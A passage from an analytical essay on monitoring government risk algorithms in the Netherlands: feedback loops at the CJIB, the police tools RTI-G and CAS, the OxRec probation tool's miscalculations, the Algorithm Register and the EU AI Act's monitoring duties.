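When Steen and colleagues discuss feedback, they mostly warn that an algorithm without it can go on making the same mistakes, a point they take from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. But feedback can also make mistakes worse. Boekema and Heeger warn that an agency can distort its data if it retrains an algorithm on the outcomes of cases the algorithm itself selected. The distortion can then reinforce itself and exaggerate differences between groups.

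This could happen at the CJIB because a phone call can persuade somebody to pay. If the agency trained a new tree on who had paid, the people it had phoned would look like better payers, partly because of the calls. The new tree would then favour people like them, and others would stay off the list. Using only cases that went to a bailiff, as the agency did for the original tree, would not avoid the problem, because people who paid after a call would never reach the bailiff and so would be missing from the data.

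The CJIB told Boekema and Heeger that it monitors how well the tree predicts and selects new training data to prevent bias, including self-reinforcement. It also checks whether the new model is stable and can be generalised. These are the right aims, but Boekema and Heeger do not report how the agency selects the data, so an outsider cannot judge whether it succeeds. Good predictions would not be enough to show this, because a call can help bring about the payment that the tree predicted. Random calls would also help here by giving the agency cases that the tree had not chosen.

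Labels can also create a feedback loop. Steen and colleagues fear that if an algorithm gives many people in one social or cultural group the same label, others will stigmatise the group and treat the label as a fact about its members. Boekema and Heeger discuss this for algorithms meant to find people who struggle to act on what they know. The ability to do so is weakly related to education, which can be related to migration background, so an agency might unintentionally select partly by background. Boekema and Heeger also cite a warning from the Scientific Council for Government Policy that people with such a label may no longer seem self-reliant to others, or may feel excused from making an effort. If they then do less for themselves, the label will look more accurate than it was at the start.

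### Explicability

Without explicability, people would find it hard to judge who controls a system, examine its errors or contest its results. Steen and colleagues see the "problem of many hands" as an obstacle, because it can be hard to determine who is responsible for a result when many people contribute to it. They imagine an official who tells a citizen that the computer's answer is no, admits to not knowing why, and sends the citizen elsewhere without being able to say where.

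The violence score involves many hands: the officers who wrote the reports, the experts and developers who made the word list and, in fast use, an RTIC employee and a patrol officer. If the patrol officer handcuffed a harmless man, each could truthfully describe a small part of what happened, and the man might still get no explanation.

This problem exists from the first day, so it is not in itself drift. But it can grow as employees leave and developers change the weights. It also grows when people in the middle of the chain quietly change their role, as the intelligence officers did when they replaced predictions with their own judgement. The resulting advice came from the officers, so examining the algorithm would not have explained it.

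Steen and colleagues hope that research on explainable AI will help. It may help citizens and auditors, but the short explanations that Selten and colleagues gave police officers did not significantly change their trust. To explain a decision, the police would also need a record of which version of the algorithm produced the score, which reports it used, and what the RTIC employee told the patrol.

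## Step three: monitoring a system in use and responding

Steen and colleagues picture a system in use as two loops. The inner loop contains the input data, the algorithm, its output, and the feedback that people use to correct it. Project teams normally treat this loop as their job. The outer loop contains the higher-order impacts on the organisation and society, and the feedback through which the agency learns about them. Teams often leave it out of scope because these impacts come later and are hard to foresee.

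At the CJIB, callers can give inner-loop feedback by telling the developers when somebody on the list has already paid. But suppose people learn that the agency phones those who do not pay, and some start waiting for the call while their surcharges add up. Callers would not report an error, because everyone they phoned would have an unpaid fine. To notice the change, the agency would have to compare how people pay their fines from year to year.

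Steen and colleagues make a tentative recommendation for each element:

- Input: prevent bias in the training data and in the data the system later works with, be open about both, and ask why some sources are in and others out.
- Algorithm: consider experts' knowledge in place of machine learning, analyse the harm that each kind of error does, and choose a type of algorithm that staff can explain in words the listener understands.
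- Output: let officials combine the advice with their own judgement, on the assumption that they are able to spot harmful results.
- Feedback: give officials and citizens ways to push back and get mistakes corrected.
- Higher-order impacts: monitor how the system affects the wider organisation and society over time.
- Higher-order feedback: make sure this information reaches the agency, for example through frequent critical reviews of its objectives and results.

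For the outer loop, an agency has to "zoom out", as Steen, Timan and Van de Poel call it. It looks at the process and organisation around the algorithm and at the years of use after launch.

This is good advice, but it gives the least detail where agencies need it most. Steen and colleagues do not say who should carry out the reviews or what finding should make an agency stop. They also suggest using CRISP-DM to organise higher-order feedback, but den Hengst and Wijsman pointed out that this procedure ends when the team delivers its product.

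### Trials and living labs

An agency can limit the damage from surprises by starting small. Steen and colleagues propose "testing zones" or "living labs", where developers, users and other stakeholders try out a technology and examine its ethics, its costs and its fit with social norms, as well as whether it works. Such trials need careful design, tailored conditions and a time limit. Steen and colleagues cite van de Poel's 2016 framework for experimental technology, whose conditions include that people know they are part of an experiment and can withdraw from it.

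Dutch police were already running what they called living labs, which Amnesty International criticized in *We Sense Trouble* (2020). Police in the town of Roermond recorded passing cars with cameras and other sensors, and an algorithm scored the chance that the people inside had come to steal. The project targeted "mobile banditry", a label the police applied mainly to people from Eastern Europe. Amnesty objected that the police were using the public as guinea pigs, and wanted the project stopped.

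The Roermond trial does not meet van de Poel's conditions, because drivers cannot withdraw from a trial that covers the road into town. Amnesty's criticism therefore doesn't refute the proposal for careful trials, but it shows that calling a project a "living lab" does little to guarantee that it is careful. It also points to a difficulty peculiar to policing, where even a small trial can lead to officers stopping a real person. Police could avoid this by testing an algorithm on old records without acting on its scores, but they would then learn nothing about how officers respond to the scores.

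In June 2026, Amnesty went beyond asking for better trials and called for a ban on risk profiling by government algorithms, Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* for the magazine *Binnenlands Bestuur*. It also called for agencies to stop such profiling without waiting for the ban. For anyone who accepts this position, step three does not apply in these cases, because monitoring presupposes that the system may be used.

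### Why learning from use is not enough

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it is hard to change. Software seems to escape this dilemma because developers can watch how people use a program and update it within days. Some scholars of innovation therefore think software developers should spend less effort than other inventors on anticipating effects and more on observing them.

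This works well when the people harmed by a fault are also the users whose behaviour the developers record. If an online shop's search function gets worse, customers leave and sales fall. A suspect whose risk score is too high generates no comparable data, so the agency has to decide beforehand what to record about him, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. An update also can't undo a month someone has already spent in prison. The Dutch police and probation service could have changed all three of the following systems at any time, and sometimes did, but they often lacked the information to know what needed changing.

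### RTI-G: scores that nobody kept

The Dutch police developed RTI-G, an instrument for scoring a person's risk of violence, in 2014. On 23 August 2023 the investigative website *Follow the Money* published a critical article about it, and members of parliament questioned the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius. By the time she replied on 13 October, the police had re-examined RTI-G and stopped using it. She explained that they could not sufficiently substantiate its usefulness, necessity or quality. Her answers appear in *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) and *Vragen van het lid Temmink* (2023), both records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

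One question was why the algorithm had given an Antillean background as much weight as three violent offences in the past year. The minister answered that the police had removed ethnicity from the algorithm in 2017, but she could not rule out that it had discriminated before then.

Members also asked how many people had received a score and what had happened to them. The police had no data, because they did not store the scores in their systems, although staff could consult reports containing them. This prevented a label from following a person from one file to the next, but it also meant that nobody could compare the scores with what people later did, or see whether some groups scored too high. The minister stressed that staff always interpreted a score alongside other information, but nobody can check this without records. The police could have kept the scores in a separate file for evaluation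 only, which officers on duty could not access. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the police had never studied confirmation bias in RTI-G and would not do so now that it was out of use.

RTI-G resembles Case B, the violence score in the 2021 paper, but neither the paper nor the minister's answers equate them. Case B was still experimental in 2021, seven years after the police developed RTI-G. However, Case B belonged to a larger programme to align existing risk models and build new ones, so a connection is possible. It is unknown whether the police ever put Case B into use.

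### CAS: ten years without a clear measure of success

Police also used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) for about ten years to estimate how likely particular kinds of crime were in an area. The newspaper *NRC* disclosed on 24 February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped it. Justice minister Van Weel gave the reasons a month later in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026). He wrote that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He added that the criteria drawn up for it fell short of current standards, and that bringing them up to date would have taken more effort than it was worth.

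A member had asked whether CAS had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success. Van Weel did not deny it, and replied that the results of prevention are hard to measure. He has a point, because if a patrol visits a street and no burglary follows, the patrol may have deterred the burglar or the prediction may have been wrong. But the police had ten years in which they could have acted on the predictions in only some districts, chosen at random, and compared these with the rest.

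The inner loop did function. Police changed the algorithm several times, partly in response to concerns about discrimination, and after 2022 they no longer used neighbourhood statistics such as income distribution. CAS also relied on crimes that citizens and businesses had reported, which makes it less prone to the loop in which patrols produce the arrests that justify more patrols. (People in some districts may still report more crime than people in others.)

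The decision to stop came from something close to an outer loop. About a year and a half before Van Weel's answer, the police had begun strengthening their oversight of algorithms, including continuous legal, technical and ethical checks. The decision is the best evidence in the Dutch record that such reviews can end a system as well as adjust it. However, it took most of a decade, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

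### OxRec: eight years of wrong calculations

The three Dutch probation organisations introduced OxRec in 2018. It uses thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. Probation workers used it more than 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors and courts. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in which it concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly.

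The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which happened to cancel out another mistake concerning short prison terms. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the formula for general reoffending, instead of the published model's 0.571. Two further problems came from deliberate choices. The tool treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got too low a score. Because the probation service did not want to use migration background, everyone received 30.75 per cent of its weight, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data. The service had good reason to drop that variable, but the developers should then have recalculated all the other weights.

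The Inspectorate ran OxRec with and without these faults on every possible combination of inputs:

| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, responded in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He wrote that the errors were in the local software and that the original developers had no part in that. The Inspectorate's findings do not contradict this. He also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because researchers had revised it for the Dutch population. Both sides are partly right, because the researchers tested the model on Dutch data and lowered everyone's score in the same way, but kept the weights calculated from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009.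 The tool was also worse at telling reoffenders from others on the Dutch data, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Fazel's main objection was that the Inspectorate had exaggerated the effect. He simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent, close to the Inspectorate's own result for violent reoffending. For reoffending in general, however, the Inspectorate found that OxRec was on average 4.9 percentage points too low where it underestimated the risk and 6.2 points too high where it overestimated it. Fazel's average may look reassuring because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a court judges one person at a time, and near the boundary between "medium" and "high" even a small error can change the label. Fazel also pointed out that at most 3 percent of people in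 comparable groups have a severe mental illness. This makes the average error small but does not reduce the error for those people. Both sets of results come from simulations rather than counts of real cases.

These were first-order errors, and an ordinary software test would have exposed the swapped formulas. The correct formulas were public, so anybody at the probation service could have compared them with the code. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, and the service did not validate them periodically. From 2020 it could also have checked the first predictions against who had reoffended. Explicability was of little use here because nobody had the job of checking the algorithms.

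The probation workers were a weak safeguard too. Their final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, and they heard in a training podcast that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. They also saw the score in the software immediately before they had to enter their conclusion.

### A warning from 2020

OxRec includes a score for the neighbourhood where a person lives. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that this could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not origin. Neither reply addressed van Dijck's argument that the neighbourhood score can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

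The service also defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it had a minimal impact, changing the predicted chance by 0 to 2 per cent on average. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate argued that this small effect counted against using the score. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use such a variable only if, among other things, it substantially improves the predictions. The Inspectorate raised the same concern about income, and found that the service had taken no steps in five years to measure or reduce possible discrimination. So the service had anticipation, supplied by an outsider, but lacked responsiveness.

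The Inspectorate informed the probation boards of its first findings in July 2025. The boards corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary wrote that the service would examine both variables and wanted to resume using OxRec after improving it. Until then, colleagues would check one another's advice. He regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed the advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Workers could have made this possible to establish by recording their own estimate before they saw the score.

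### The fine collection system today

The CJIB lists its algorithm in the national Algorithm Register as in use since June 2021, the month after Steen and colleagues published their paper. The agency had been considering a random forest and outside data, but its register entry, last changed in December 2024, still describes a decision tree that uses only the CJIB's own data on traffic fines.

That is reassuring about the design but gives little information about the effects. The CJIB writes that it continuously monitors the algorithm's performance and regularly evaluates whether it has unintended negative effects, which is almost what the outer loop requires. The entry contains no results, so a reader cannot tell what the agency measures or whether it has found anything. The field for an impact assessment is empty, though someone may still have carried one out. In the entry, the agency provides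 a contact form and says it is open to feedback, but it describes no procedure for the legal objections it had wanted to allow.

A register entry is weak evidence that a system works properly. The Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 15 December 2025, also lists OxRec as "in use" and has the same field empty. By then the probation boards had known about the tool's faults for five months.

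### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, makes part of the outer loop a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include tools for predicting whether someone will reoffend. Providers must monitor these systems after putting them on the market. Agencies that use them must monitor their operation, arrange human oversight and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. For systems public bodies were already using, most of these duties apply only from 2 August 2030, the date the Inspectorate gives for OxRec in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. Staff training in AI is already compulsory. Data protection law also already requires a privacy impact assessment for profiling tools such as OxRec, but the probation service had not made one.

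Whether OxRec falls under the Act is disputed. The probation service argued that it is not an AI system, since it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, reject that argument because the Act does not require a system to adapt during use. They are less sure about the Inspectorate's view that OxRec counts as AI because a statistical method derived its weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. People fixed the model's structure in advance, as in classical statistics, but the same is true of some methods that computer scientists call machine learning.

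The Inspectorate concluded that three other probation tools fall outside the Act because people devised their scoring rules. By that reasoning, a violence score like the one in Case B, which uses a word list and weights chosen by experts, might also be exempt from the Act's monitoring duties.

Even where the Act applies, an agency that does only the minimum will learn too little. OxRec predicts what a person will do over two years. If the probation service deleted its logs after the minimum six months, it would no longer have the predictions by the time it could check them.
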